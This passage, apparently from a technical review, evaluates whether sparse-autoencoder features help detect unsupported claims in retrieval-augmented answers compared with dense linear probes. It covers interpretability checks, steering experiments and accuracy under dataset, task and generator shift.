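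A dense linear probe on Gemma 2 9B generalized better than probes on SAE features. It reached an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on shifted ones. No single SAE feature fit even the training data well. Probes with about 20 features fit it and were nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but they did worse on the shifted ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

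Smith and colleagues also tested whether the SAE caused the loss by training one dense probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations and another on the originals. Using the reconstructed activations lowered the AUROC by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on shifted prompts. The SAE had thus discarded information that the probe needed mainly for shifted prompts. A detector that uses pre-activation values may avoid some of this loss.

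Smith and colleagues could not determine why the SAE probes performed worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly. The SAE may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as real ones, in which case limiting the probe to a few features would not protect against them. The team put less effort into SAE research after this experiment and other negative results.

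The SAE did help the researchers clean the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and other differences in format before the final comparison, so the SAE contributed to the dense probe's near-perfect score. They suspect they could have found the problems without an SAE, though it might have taken longer.

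Harmful intent also differs from lack of support in ways that affect the comparison. The dense probe left almost no room for improvement on harmful intent, while detectors on RAGTruth leave plenty. Max pooling also brought little benefit, because the model seems to aggregate evidence of harmful intent at the end of the user's turn. The evidence that a date is unsupported may be clearest at the date itself, in which case pooling would help more. These results justify requiring a strong dense baseline for RAG, but they don't show which detector would perform better.

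### When an SAE may still be worth using

In their October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a well-tuned supervised probe when the target is known in advance, and giving it as many labels as the SAE gets. They find an SAE more compelling when its features help people discover things they were not looking for, serve many different questions, or have been shown to improve precision or reduce cost. A hallucination detector has a known target, whether the context supports the answer, so their advice implies trying the dense probe first.

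One argument for using SAE features in RAG is that they are compact. Xiong and colleagues have shown that a few features retain more of the signal than a few raw coordinates, but the argument also needs a comparison with a few learned directions. Computation is not a reason to prefer SAE features, because a thousand of them take more than an attention-pooled probe, and both take little compared with running the reader model. If compactness means fewer things for a person to check, the detector should also stay accurate with perhaps 20 features, because a thousand curves are too many to read.

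SAE features could also make flags easier to understand. A dense probe combines everything it has learned into one score, while a GAM on SAE features divides the score into parts that may each have a meaning. This helps only if the features are described correctly. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, a feature that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989 was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Dense probes can also be partly interpreted. Kantamneni and colleagues trained one to separate human from machine-written text, ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and found that it responded mostly to punctuation. An SAE feature had led them to the same flaw in the dataset, where machine-written texts ended in a full stop more often than human ones. To show that SAE explanations are worth having, someone would need to give one group of reviewers those explanations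 and another group the tokens that a dense probe scores highest, then measure which group finds more of the errors.

One SAE dictionary can also serve detectors for unsupported claims, toxic language and many other things, so people can study a feature once and apply what they learn to several detectors. This is a stronger argument for reuse than saving computation, which is again a weak argument because encoding the full dictionary for Llama 2 7B takes as many multiplications per token as running 131,000 separate linear probes. But the feature must keep its meaning on new data, which the "living room" feature did not do in French.

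Using an SAE to check a dataset for shortcuts needs less proof, because a person can confirm each suspicion directly. On RAGTruth, a builder could check whether any top-ranked features respond to JSON fields or to one generator's favourite phrases. Smith and colleagues point out that the SAE need not belong to the model the final probe uses, since the flaws are in the data. A builder could therefore inspect RAGTruth with a public SAE for Gemma and deploy a dense probe on another model.

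### The missing experiment

A direct test would train RAGLens and an attention-pooled dense probe on the same RAG labels, with the same reader model. A third detector, using raw activations in the RAGLens pipeline, would help show whether any difference comes from the SAE or from the pooling and the classifier. Each detector should get the same number of tuning attempts and its own layer, chosen on validation data from the layers that have an SAE. All three should also use the same prompt, because a prompt that describes the checking task could change the activations they use. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) studies such prompts alongside SAEs.

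The detectors may perform similarly, so the test set has to be large enough to tell them apart. With 450 RAGTruth answers and AUROCs near 0.84, the standard error of the difference is about 0.019, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two estimates. A lead below 0.04 would then be hard to distinguish from chance. Using all 2,700 test answers would reduce the standard error to about 0.008, or somewhat more because six answers share each source. The AUROC should be calculated within each task and generator and then averaged, so that a detector can't raise its score by recognising GPT-4's style.

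The same trained detectors should then be tested on AggreFact, TofuEval and a RAGTruth task left out of training, with no new labels. Xiong and colleagues report transfer results of this kind for RAGLens but not for raw activations. Also scoring the detectors on RAGTruth's corrected test labels would show whether the CoLA result carries over and whether SAE features are better at catching errors the original annotators missed.

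Xiong and colleagues do not report a comparison of SAEs and dense probes for RAG with matched labels and tuning. Lamsiyah and colleagues still list such a comparison as future work, though not specifically for RAG. The nearest evidence is the CORTEX study. Its detector, which uses raw activations, was about as good as the SAE-based RAGLens at flagging whole answers to RAGTruth's questions as hallucinated. But CORTEX is much more elaborate than the dense probe a builder would try first.

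## Explaining a flag and revising the answer

RAGLens scores an answer by adding up one contribution per feature, so a reviewer can see which features raised the score, by how much, and at which words they peaked. A model can also use those words to revise the answer.

### Splitting a score into contributions

Suppose a café's record gives its hours as 8:00 to 16:00 and has a null field for outdoor seating. A model writes, "The café is open from 8 AM to 6 PM and offers outdoor seating." The closing time is wrong, and nothing in the record supports the seating. A detector with only four features might score this answer as follows:

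| Feature | Token where it peaks | Largest value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported times | "6" | 2.4 | +1.3 |
| Amenities | "seating" | 1.8 | +0.7 |
| Details copied from the source | "8" | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| Lists | "and" | 0.4 | −0.1 |

With a constant β₀ of −0.3, the total is 1.0, and the probability that the answer is unsupported is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 0.73. Without the time feature's contribution, the total would be −0.3 and the probability 0.43.

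Each contribution comes from the feature's shape function. For unsupported times, this curve might have four steps:

| Largest value in the answer | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | −0.4 |
| 0.3 to 1 | −0.2 |
| 1 to 2 | +0.6 |
| Above 2 | +1.3 |

The curve is the same for every answer, so a builder can inspect it once. Xiong and colleagues centre each curve on zero, so a value of +1.3 is relative to the average answer.

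The contributions add up exactly to the score, but they are easy to misread because max pooling counts only a feature's highest value. If the opening time were also wrong, with a value of 2.2, correcting the closing time would leave the contribution at +1.3. A reviewer should look at every token where the feature is high, not only at the peak. Max pooling also affects features that lower the score, since one correctly copied detail lowers it by the full 0.6 even if the rest of the answer is invented.

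Correcting one error can also hide another. Suppose someone changes "6 PM" to "4 PM", and the time feature's highest value falls to 0.5. Its contribution becomes −0.2, the total becomes −0.5, and the probability falls to 0.38. At a cutoff of 0.5, the answer now passes, although it still contains the unsupported claim that the café has outdoor seating.

RAGLens uses 1,000 features, so a list of the top few may leave out most of the score. If each feature typically added or subtracted 0.05, independently of the others, their total would typically vary by 0.05 × √1000, or about 1.6, which is more than the largest contribution in the example. Feature splitting makes this worse. If ten similar features share one concept, each may contribute little and none may make the list. A display of the top features should at least show how much of the score they account for.

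### What the features seem to detect

Xiong and colleagues describe ten features from four reader models. These seven show the range:

| Feature | Reader model | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22790 | Llama 3.1 8B | Unsupported numbers and times | "at the age of 34", where the context gives no age |
| 17721 | Llama 3.1 8B | Prominent words that the context supports | "arrested on the spot", which is in the context |
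| 37877 | Llama 3.1 8B | Precise numbers that the passages do not support | A temperature given for the wrong stage of candy-making |
| 26530 | Llama 2 13B | Claims about amenities, especially outdoor seating | "offers outdoor seating", where the record shows none |
| 71784 | Llama 2 13B | Errors about opening hours and ratings | "no information" on Monday's hours, where the record shows the business closed |
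| 127083 | Llama 2 7B | Unsupported names, pairings, numbers and legal claims | A "Clinton-Kaine pairing" that the source never mentions |
| 121247 | Llama 3.2 1B | Invented or overstated details | "a professor of film criticism at NYU" |

The learned curve for 22790 rises steadily, so higher values always add to the score. Feature 17721 works the other way and lowers it.

Feature 22790 also peaks slightly early. In "at the age of 34", it is active on "of", before the model has produced the number. A display that highlights only the peak would mark "of" instead of "34". Highlighting a few words on either side of the peak would be safer, since the distance between the peak and the error varies between features and examples.

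Feature 26530 could be a shortcut that responds to every mention of outdoor seating, whether or not the source supports it. It is described as an "amenity assertion" detector that peaks on the phrase about outdoor seating. Because null fields cause many of RAGTruth's errors, such a feature might still predict the labels well. Comparing its values on records that list outdoor seating as true with its values on records where the field is false or null would show whether it does respond to every mention, but Xiong and colleagues do not report this comparison.

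They also suggest that larger models have more specialised features, because the descriptions for Llama 3.2 1B are vaguer than those for Llama 3.1 8B. The examples tend to support this, but there are only a few per model, and the models also differ in their SAEs and layers.

### Testing the descriptions

GPT-5 wrote the descriptions. For each feature, it received 24 examples from RAGTruth's training data, half with the highest activations and half spread across the activation range, with the feature's value at every token. It was told that the feature was related to hallucination and asked what kind of hallucination the feature detected, if any. This wording could lead GPT-5 to describe an ordinary number feature as one for unsupported numbers, though it still described feature 17721 as one for supported words.

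Xiong and colleagues then tested the description of feature 22790 on 24 answers from the test set. They gave GPT-5 the description and each answer, with the three most active tokens highlighted, and had it predict the feature's activation on a scale from 0 to 5. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the real activations, so they accounted for about 45% of the variation. With so few answers, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.37 to 0.85.

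The choice of answers probably raised the correlation, because eight of the 24 were among those with the highest activations, and extreme cases are easier to rank. The highlighting may also have raised it, because if the marked tokens were numbers or dates, GPT-5 could give a high rating without checking the context. The description "numbers and times" might have produced just as high a correlation as "unsupported numbers and times".

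In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues count a description as moderately supported if it predicts activation on unseen examples, both positive and negative. Stronger support requires hard negatives, which are examples that resemble the positive ones but should not activate the feature. For feature 22790, these would be answers full of numbers that the context does support.

Xiong and colleagues also looked for feature 22790 outside RAGTruth, in the first 10,000 conversations of a public chat dataset. In one of the highest activations, a patient tells a doctor only "I have fever and cough", but the model writes in its notes that the patient has had symptoms "for the past two days". The feature was active just before the invented duration. In another example, the model supplied a month for a German phone bill. These examples fit the feature's description, but they come only from the top activations,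 so they don't show how often the feature is active on supported numbers.

### Editing the context

A more convincing test keeps the answer fixed and changes the context. If a feature only responds to numbers, its value should stay the same, whereas a feature for missing support should fall once the context supports the answer. Xiong and colleagues tried this with feature 37877 on one example from each RAGTruth task:

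| Task | Claim in the answer | Edit to the context | Feature on that claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | A medal is available from January 1, 2021 | Add the year 2023 | Stays high |
| | | Add the year 2021 | Falls |
| Structured data | A restaurant closes at 4:00 PM on Saturday | Change only the opening time | Stays high |
| | | Change the closing time to 16:00 | Falls |
| Question answering | Candy reaches the soft-ball stage at 245–250°F | Assign that range to the soft-ball stage | Falls |
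| | | Remove the passages | Falls |

The edits that left the claim unsupported are useful controls, because they show that changing the context doesn't lower the feature by itself.

The candy example also shows that the feature doesn't simply match numbers. The original passages already contained the range 245–250, but for the firm-ball stage. The edit changed the stage but not the numbers, and the feature's activation fell. Another passage gives 235–240 degrees for the soft-ball stage, and the edit apparently left it unchanged. If so, the edited context both supports and contradicts the answer, and one supporting sentence was enough to lower the activation.

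Removing the passages also lowered the feature's activation, even though no number in the answer then had any support. Xiong and colleagues interpret this as evidence that feature 37877 is specific to retrieval and does not track false numbers in general. The feature may therefore not activate when retrieval returns nothing. However, the test seems to have also removed the instruction to rely strictly on the passages, so either change could explain the drop.

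This is the best evidence that any RAGLens feature responds to the relation between an answer and its context. But it covers only one feature and three answers, which the researchers picked because the feature was highly active on them, and they show the changes as shading on the words, without numbers. It would be straightforward to run a larger test on a few hundred answers with a wrong date or number, editing each context once to support the answer and once to contradict it in a different way, and measuring the average change in the feature's activation. Measuring the detector's full score as well would show whether the other 999 features respond similarly.

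### Raising and suppressing features

Researchers can also change a feature's value while the model writes and see how the text changes. Xiong and colleagues did this with 22790, where the context gave no age or release date:

| Text so far | Feature set to −20 | Set to 0 | Set to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "at the age of" | "30" | "25" | "an unspecified age" |
| "scheduled to be released in" | "2016" | "the future" | "an unspecified time frame" |

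If the feature caused the inventions, suppressing it should have prevented them and raising it should have produced more, but mostly the opposite happened. In the age example, suppressing the feature left an invented number, and raising it produced an answer that gave the age as unknown. The release date example is less clear, because the output with the feature at 0 was only "the future".

This suggests that feature 22790 signals missing support but does not cause the error. It would still predict unsupported answers if the model usually writes a number even without support. Xiong and colleagues similarly suggest that the feature reflects the model's awareness of a possible hallucination.

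Another explanation is that a strong push in this direction makes words such as "unspecified" more likely, whatever the feature does at its normal values. This SAE's ReLU step never produces negative values, so −20 is outside the feature's normal range. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that strong edits can mislead. Strongly suppressing any one of three features with different labels broke a model's explanation of an engine, so the damage was not specific to one feature.

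The results for feature 71784 are harder to interpret. In one example, a restaurant's record lists Monday's hours as "0:0-0:0". With the feature at −20 or 0, the model invented hours of 11:00 to 21:00 for the whole week, and at 20 it copied the record's zeros. In the other, raising the feature changed "Mondays" to "holidays" in a statement about missing information. The feature usually activates only once the model is already writing the wrong time, so it was probably inactive at the earlier token where the researchers changed it, and setting it to 0 may have had no effect. Features that activate this late cannot prevent an error, so the researchers revised finished answers instead.

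They report no comparison with random features. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) includes such a control for tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. On one task, removing nine selected features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. The same control for feature 22790 would raise other features by a comparable amount and count how often the model wrote "unspecified".

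The method of editing matters too. Replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction also discards whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here z denotes the original feature values and z′ the edited ones. Even a clean edit can change the output through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use, so the change doesn't prove that the feature plays the same role in ordinary text.

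### Features that predict errors and features that change answers

Many features associated with errors may have no effect on the model's output. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026), Patel, Chen and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B answer multiple-choice exam questions. They looked for features more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones, but not more active on uncertain right ones. They then set these features to zero one at a time. In Llama, 68% of the 137 features tested produced almost no change in accuracy. In Gemma, 42% of 195 produced no change, and the average effect was about a hundredth of a percentage point.

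Suppressing 55 features associated with both errors and uncertainty in Llama raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and made the model far more confident, while suppressing random features changed almost nothing. Three features from the error-and-uncertainty group, all at one layer, predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.79. Features associated only with errors predicted them at near-chance levels, so they may have had little effect partly because their link to errors was weak. Patel and colleagues did not correct for testing thousands of features, and only 7.5% of Llama's error-only features stayed in that category under a looser definition of confidence.

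A null result can also come from redundancy. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, deleted features that are active on a single token (a word or word piece). With Llama Scope, the SAEs that Patel and colleagues used for Llama, the token returned to within twice its original rank among the model's predictions in 96–98% of cases. Other parts of the model can apparently make up for a missing feature, so the feature may have a role even though deleting it changes little.

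Some SAE features affect how a model uses its context. Xin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Latents Steer Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found features that affect whether a model relies on the context or its memory, and whether it answers or declines. Changing these features altered the attention of the model's retrieval heads, which bring in information from the passages, and this changed the model's behaviour. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2025) also used SAE features to control whether a model followed the context or its memory, and reported a 10% improvement over earlier methods that edit activations.

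Those researchers chose features that separate two kinds of behaviour, whereas RAGLens chooses features that predict a label, which doesn't favour features that affect the model's behaviour. Raising feature 22790 made the model admit that a detail was missing, so it would be worth checking whether it overlaps with the features for declining to answer. Relying more on the context helps only if the context is right, so Lamsiyah and colleagues advise measuring which source the model uses separately from whether its answer is correct.

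### Checks with randomised autoencoders

A readable description can come from an SAE that has learned little. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ordinary SAEs and versions with random parts. One version had fixed random directions, another had a fixed random encoder, and a third could learn directions only close to random starting points. The randomised SAEs came close to the ordinary ones:

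| Test | Randomised | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions predict activation | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classifying text with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

With tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

The best version was less constrained than "random" suggests. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but that still allows a similarity of 0.6 with some learned concept. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304-coordinate activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The versions with fully fixed parts did worse. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of features had descriptions that scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests, not a rejection of SAEs.

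They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare, and checked which ones SAEs recovered. Three of the four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them common, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. If real models are similar, an SAE may have no feature for a rare kind of error, and the detector's explanation would then name the SAE's nearest feature instead.

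In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which cannot have learned anything about language. For larger models, descriptions of the resulting features often predicted their activation about as well as descriptions of trained models' features did. But the random models' features were simpler. Most responded to only one or a few tokens, even in late layers, where trained models' features respond to a wider range.

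The correlation of 0.67 for feature 22790 is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to detect missing support, because a feature that simply responds to certain words could produce a similar correlation. The context edits are more informative, since a feature that depends only on the current word would not change when the passage does. One could test this directly by running RAGLens with a randomised SAE and comparing its accuracy and response to context edits with those of the original. Each SAE in the study by Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so the test would need little compute.

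### Using flags to revise answers

Xiong and colleagues also tested whether RAGLens can help a model correct itself. They started with 450 RAGTruth answers by Llama 2 7B and asked the same model to revise them in two ways. The simpler prompt was "There are hallucinations in your output. Please revise it." The other added a list of suspicious spans, taken from the words where the contributing features were active. Human annotators and three language models then judged the results. The table gives the share of answers with unsupported content, with the number of answers in brackets:

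| Judge | Answers judged | Original | After a warning | After a warning with marked spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 45 | 71% (32) | 62% (28) | 56% (25) |
| GPT-4o | 450 | 37.8% (170) | 36.4% (164) | 34.2% (154) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 450 | 43.8% (197) | 42.2% (190) | 39.1% (176) |
| o3 | 450 | 64.4% (290) | 60.4% (272) | 58.9% (265) |

All four judges ranked the results in the same order, but most of the gains are small. After the warning with marked spans, GPT-4o found unsupported content in only 16 fewer of the 170 answers. The human annotators saw a larger improvement but still found errors in 25 of the 45 revised answers.

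The human sample is too small to show that marking spans helps more than a plain warning, since the difference is only three answers. The annotators also disagreed on about a fifth of their judgements. The total improvement of seven answers is stronger evidence. Chance alone would produce a change that large less than 2% of the time if no answer got worse, but about 9% of the time if ten improved and three got worse. Xiong and colleagues report only the overall rates, which do not distinguish these cases.

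A second RAGLens detector, based on Llama 3.1 8B, also scored the revisions. By its scores, the warning fixed 29 answers and the marked spans fixed 36. This detector was trained on the same kind of labels as the one that gave the feedback, so the two may miss the same errors, and a revision could lower the second detector's score without removing the error.

The experiment did not include a warning that listed random spans. Any list of suspicious phrases might make the model check its answer more closely or delete more of it, even if the phrases were chosen at random. To show that RAGLens's choice of words helps, its spans would have to outperform the same number of random spans of similar length. RAGLens's spans may be imprecise, since the *CORTEX* study found that it ranked unsupported tokens less well than *CORTEX* did. Comparing the warning with a plain request to check the answer, with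 no claim that it contains errors, would show how much the warning itself contributes.

A lower error rate also doesn't show that the answers got better. A model can remove every unsupported claim by deleting nearly everything, so the evaluation should also measure how much correct and relevant information remains. False alarms make this more important, because the prompt states as fact that the answer contains hallucinations. If RAGLens wrongly flags 24% of supported answers, about 52 of the roughly 216 supported answers in this set would get a false warning, and the model might remove or change correct statements. Reporting separate results for correctly and wrongly flagged answers would show how often this happens.

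## How far accuracy falls on new datasets, tasks and models

Most of the scores so far come from detectors trained and tested on answers from the same dataset. In use, detectors are applied to other documents and tasks, and to answers from other generators. Researchers call this difference distribution shift.

### Between datasets

Xiong and colleagues trained RAGLens on one dataset and tested it on the others, without new labels. The table gives AUROC with Llama 2 7B as the reader model. The bottom row shows the result of prompting the same model to reason step by step about whether the context supports the answer.

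| Training data | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on AggreFact | Tested on TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.881 | 0.802 | 0.764 |
| AggreFact | 0.533 | 0.833 | 0.612 |
| TofuEval | 0.775 | 0.616 | 0.785 |
| None (prompt only) | 0.484 | 0.574 | 0.556 |

The detector trained on RAGTruth stays fairly accurate on other datasets. Its best possible balanced accuracy falls from about 0.80 on RAGTruth to 0.73 on AggreFact and 0.69 on TofuEval, assuming its scores for supported and unsupported answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The detector trained on AggreFact does much worse and is barely better than guessing on RAGTruth. With Llama 2 13B as the reader, its AUROC there is 0.467, so it tends to score supported answers slightly higher than unsupported ones. If the test covered all 2,700 of RAGTruth's test answers, the standard error would be about 0.012, so the gap below the chance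 level of 0.5 is probably not just noise.

Comparing scores along a row mixes the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the test set. TofuEval seems to be hard for RAGLens in general, because even a detector trained on it reaches only 0.785. It is cleaner to compare two detectors on the same test set, one trained on that dataset and one trained elsewhere. This table shows how much AUROC the second detector loses:

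| Trained on | Tested on | Loss, Llama 2 7B | Loss, Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | TofuEval | 0.021 | 0.056 |
| RAGTruth | AggreFact | 0.031 | 0.045 |
| TofuEval | RAGTruth | 0.106 | 0.133 |
| AggreFact | TofuEval | 0.172 | 0.164 |
| TofuEval | AggreFact | 0.217 | 0.256 |
| AggreFact | RAGTruth | 0.348 | 0.401 |

By this measure, a developer who wants to check meeting summaries but has only RAGTruth's labels loses at most about 0.06. The true loss may be larger, because Xiong and colleagues don't report how many answers the AggreFact and TofuEval detectors were trained on, and a detector trained on few answers is easy to match.

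The paper uses a more lenient comparison, with the prompt in the bottom row. Across both readers, RAGLens beats the prompt in 11 of the 12 transfers between datasets. But the prompt performs close to chance, so it is an easy baseline to beat. For example, the AggreFact detector's 0.533 on RAGTruth counts as an improvement on the prompt's 0.484, though neither score is high enough to be useful. If the prompt outputs only yes or no, it also can't rank answers within either group, so its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy. A strong judge model or a dedicated text checker would have been a more informative comparison, since neither needs labels from the new dataset.

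### Between tasks

RAGTruth's three tasks allow a tighter test, because the generators and the labelling rules stay the same. These are the AUROCs with Llama 2 7B:

| Training task | Tested on summaries | Tested on questions | Tested on structured data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.819 | 0.825 | 0.644 |
| Questions | 0.708 | 0.884 | 0.661 |
| Structured data | 0.539 | 0.662 | 0.845 |

A detector trained only on summaries transfers fairly well to question answering, scoring 0.825, which is 0.058 below one trained on questions. Transfer to and from descriptions written from structured data is worse. A detector trained on these descriptions scores 0.539 on summaries, and detectors trained on either of the other tasks score below 0.67 on the descriptions. Llama 2 13B shows a similar pattern, although its structured-data detector does better on questions, at 0.737.

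Xiong and colleagues conclude that summaries are the best task to train on because the summary detector generalises further than the other two. But the only task new to both the summary and question detectors is structured data, where the question detector does very slightly better with both readers (0.661 against 0.644, and 0.667 against 0.663). The case for summaries over questions therefore rests on the summary detector doing better on questions than the question detector does on summaries. Those are different test sets, and the questions seem easier, since with Llama 2 13B the summary detector scores 0.833 on questions but only 0.754 on summaries, the task it was trained on.

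### Whether diverse training data explains the pattern

Xiong and colleagues attribute RAGTruth's better transfer to its diversity, since it covers several tasks while AggreFact and TofuEval cover one each. Diversity may be part of the explanation, but detectors trained on the two single-task datasets transfer very differently. The one trained on TofuEval scores 0.775 on RAGTruth, only 0.01 below its score on TofuEval itself, while the one trained on AggreFact scores 0.533 on RAGTruth. Training on one task was also enough for transfer from RAGTruth's summaries to its questions.

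Differences between the models that generated the text fit the pattern somewhat better. RAGTruth and TofuEval contain answers by large language models, while AggreFact's summaries come from older and smaller ones. This could explain why the AggreFact detector fails on RAGTruth and the TofuEval detector doesn't, and why the TofuEval detector scores only 0.616 on AggreFact even though both datasets consist of summaries. It does not explain why the RAGTruth detector scores 0.802 on AggreFact. Shared subject matter may help in that case, because both datasets include summaries of news articles.

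Training set size is another possible explanation. RAGTruth has up to 15,090 training answers, and a detector trained on more examples should learn fewer accidental patterns. But within RAGTruth, the structured data task has slightly more training answers than either of the other tasks, and detectors trained on it transfer worst, so size can't be the only explanation.

Datasets also differ in their rules for labeling hallucinations. If two datasets assign opposite labels to similar answers, a detector's AUROC falls when it moves from one to the other, even if it responds to the same errors in both.

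None of these runs varies only the diversity of the training data, so RAGTruth's advantage could just as easily come from its size or its news summaries. Isolating the effect of diversity would require training one detector on answers from all three RAGTruth tasks and another on the same number of answers from a single task, then testing both on AggreFact and TofuEval.

### Answers from other generators

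Xiong and colleagues tested RAGLens on text that the reader model didn't write, using six readers, from Qwen3 0.6B to Llama 2 13B, and the answers in RAGTruth, AggreFact and TofuEval. RAGLens did better with every reader than the same model's step-by-step verdict. The *CORTEX* study also ran RAGLens on answers by various models, using three newer readers.

Each reader model had its own SAE, feature ranking and GAM, so these results don't show that features transfer between readers. Feature 127083 in Llama 2 7B's SAE responds to unsupported names and numbers, but Llama 2 13B's SAE has only about 82,000 features, so none has that number. Feature numbers are also arbitrary, so features with the same number in two SAEs need not correspond. The procedure carries over, and so does the finding that a finished answer and its context contain enough information for several different readers to detect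 hallucinations.

*InterpDetect* (2025) adapts the two scores from *ReDeEP*, which measure how much an answer draws on the context and how much on the model's stored knowledge. For the context score, it splits the context and the answer into chunks. For each attention head, it then finds the context chunk most relevant to an answer chunk and measures how similar the two chunks' embeddings are. These scores are defined the same way in every open-weight model, whereas an SAE feature exists in only one. But the heads and layers of two models don't correspond either, so a classifier that uses the scores would probably still need refitting for each new model.

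The cross-generator tests also don't show how well RAGLens works on answers from a generator that was absent from its training data. RAGTruth's training and test sets contain answers from the same six models, so even when the reader didn't write the answers being tested, the classifier was trained on other answers by the same generators. Only the transfers between datasets involve new generators, and there the documents and labelling rules change too.

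If the tests between tasks pooled all six generators, the detector might also have gained from recognising which model wrote an answer, because models that make many errors on one task tend to make many on the others. Based on Niu and colleagues' counts, ranking answers only by their generator's error rate on summaries would give an AUROC of about 0.70 on questions and 0.84 on structured data. RAGLens trained on summaries does better than this on questions (0.825) but far worse on structured data (0.644). It evidently didn't learn a way of recognising generators that works across tasks, which makes its result on questions more convincing.

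Xiong and colleagues suggest that a reader's size matters more than how its developers trained it, because larger readers generally gave better detectors. But the detectors for Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B scored about the same on all three datasets. The SAE for Llama 2 7B also keeps 192 features per token, while those for Llama 2 13B and the two Qwen3 models keep 16, so a weak result could come from the SAE as easily as from the reader.

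### Other detectors under shift

*HalluSAE* provides the closest comparison between SAE features and dense activations on a new dataset, although it concerns factual errors in general and not RAG. Its researchers trained detectors for Gemma 2 9B on 1,440 examples from HaluEval, then tested them on 360 others and on 4,000 examples from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions:

| Detector | AUROC on HaluEval | AUROC on TriviaQA | Change |
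|---|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE (100 SAE features) | 0.929 | 0.804 | −0.124 |
| HaloScope (dense activations) | 0.844 | 0.789 | −0.054 |
| SAPLMA (dense probe) | 0.791 | 0.643 | −0.148 |
| Semantic entropy (uncertainty) | 0.628 | 0.719 | +0.091 |

The paper's results don't clearly support its claim that SAE features have "superior robustness to domain shift". HalluSAE has the highest AUROC on both datasets, but its AUROC falls by more than twice as much as HaloScope's. Its lead over HaloScope shrinks from 0.085, which is more than three standard errors, to 0.015, which could easily be due to chance. The choice of layers also matters less on the new dataset. With 100 features from different sets of 13 layers, AUROC ranges from 0.81 to 0.93 on HaluEval and from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA.

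The drop for SAPLMA shows that a dense truthfulness probe can transfer badly too. Dubanowska and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about detectors based on internal activations. Still, the differences between the two columns only roughly measure the effect of the shift. Semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, does better on TriviaQA than on HaluEval, so the two test sets probably differ in difficulty. A detector trained on TriviaQA would have made it possible to separate the effect of the shift from that of difficulty.

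*LatentAudit* reports a smaller loss for a dense detector that checks answers against retrieved text. Yu and colleagues calibrated the detector on biomedical questions from PubMedQA and tested it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two Wikipedia passages, then did the reverse. They report a loss of 2–3 points, comparing each result with the score on the dataset used for calibration. When the test set is held fixed instead, calibrating on the other dataset lowers AUROC by 0.012 on HotpotQA (from 0.928 to 0.916) and by 0.040 on PubMedQA (from 0.942 to 0.902).

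Both losses are small, but the shift is milder than the one between AggreFact and RAGTruth. The researchers created the unsupported cases in both datasets by giving the model contradictory evidence, so the subject changes while the kind of error stays the same. They also present the result as evidence that a cutoff chosen on one dataset works on the other, but AUROC can't show this because it doesn't depend on the cutoff. AUROC does depend on the transferred covariance matrix, which determines how much a difference in each direction counts. The detector also includes a learned projection from the retrieved text to the model's activations, and the researchers don't say whether they refitted it for the new dataset.

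### Shifts without a test

The experiments on RAGLens and HalluSAE leave out several shifts that a detector would meet in practice.

The most obvious gap is that none of these tests measures how well an SAE detector works on answers by models from 2025 or 2026. RAGTruth's six models date from 2023, and AggreFact's are older. The *CORTEX* study updates the reader models but keeps RAGTruth's answers. Reusing older answers is common. In September 2026, *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) still tested its detector on RAGTruth answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama models. If newer models make fewer crude errors, such as inventing outdoor seating, a detector that learned mainly from those errors could miss many of the remaining ones.

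There is almost no evidence on other languages, apart from isolated cases such as the German phone bill and the "living room" feature that failed in French. Lamsiyah and colleagues review studies that find features linked to particular languages, but warn that this doesn't show a feature has the same function in another language. Training RAGLens on English answers and testing it on translations would be a simple start.

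Long contexts are also untested. The main RAGLens results use Llama 2, which is limited to 4,096 tokens. Prompts in the *CORTEX* study average about 1,700 units, probably characters, on both of its datasets, so a typical prompt would be about 300 words long. When a system retrieves fifty pages, the model must attend to much more text, and the one sentence that contradicts the answer may be thousands of tokens away.

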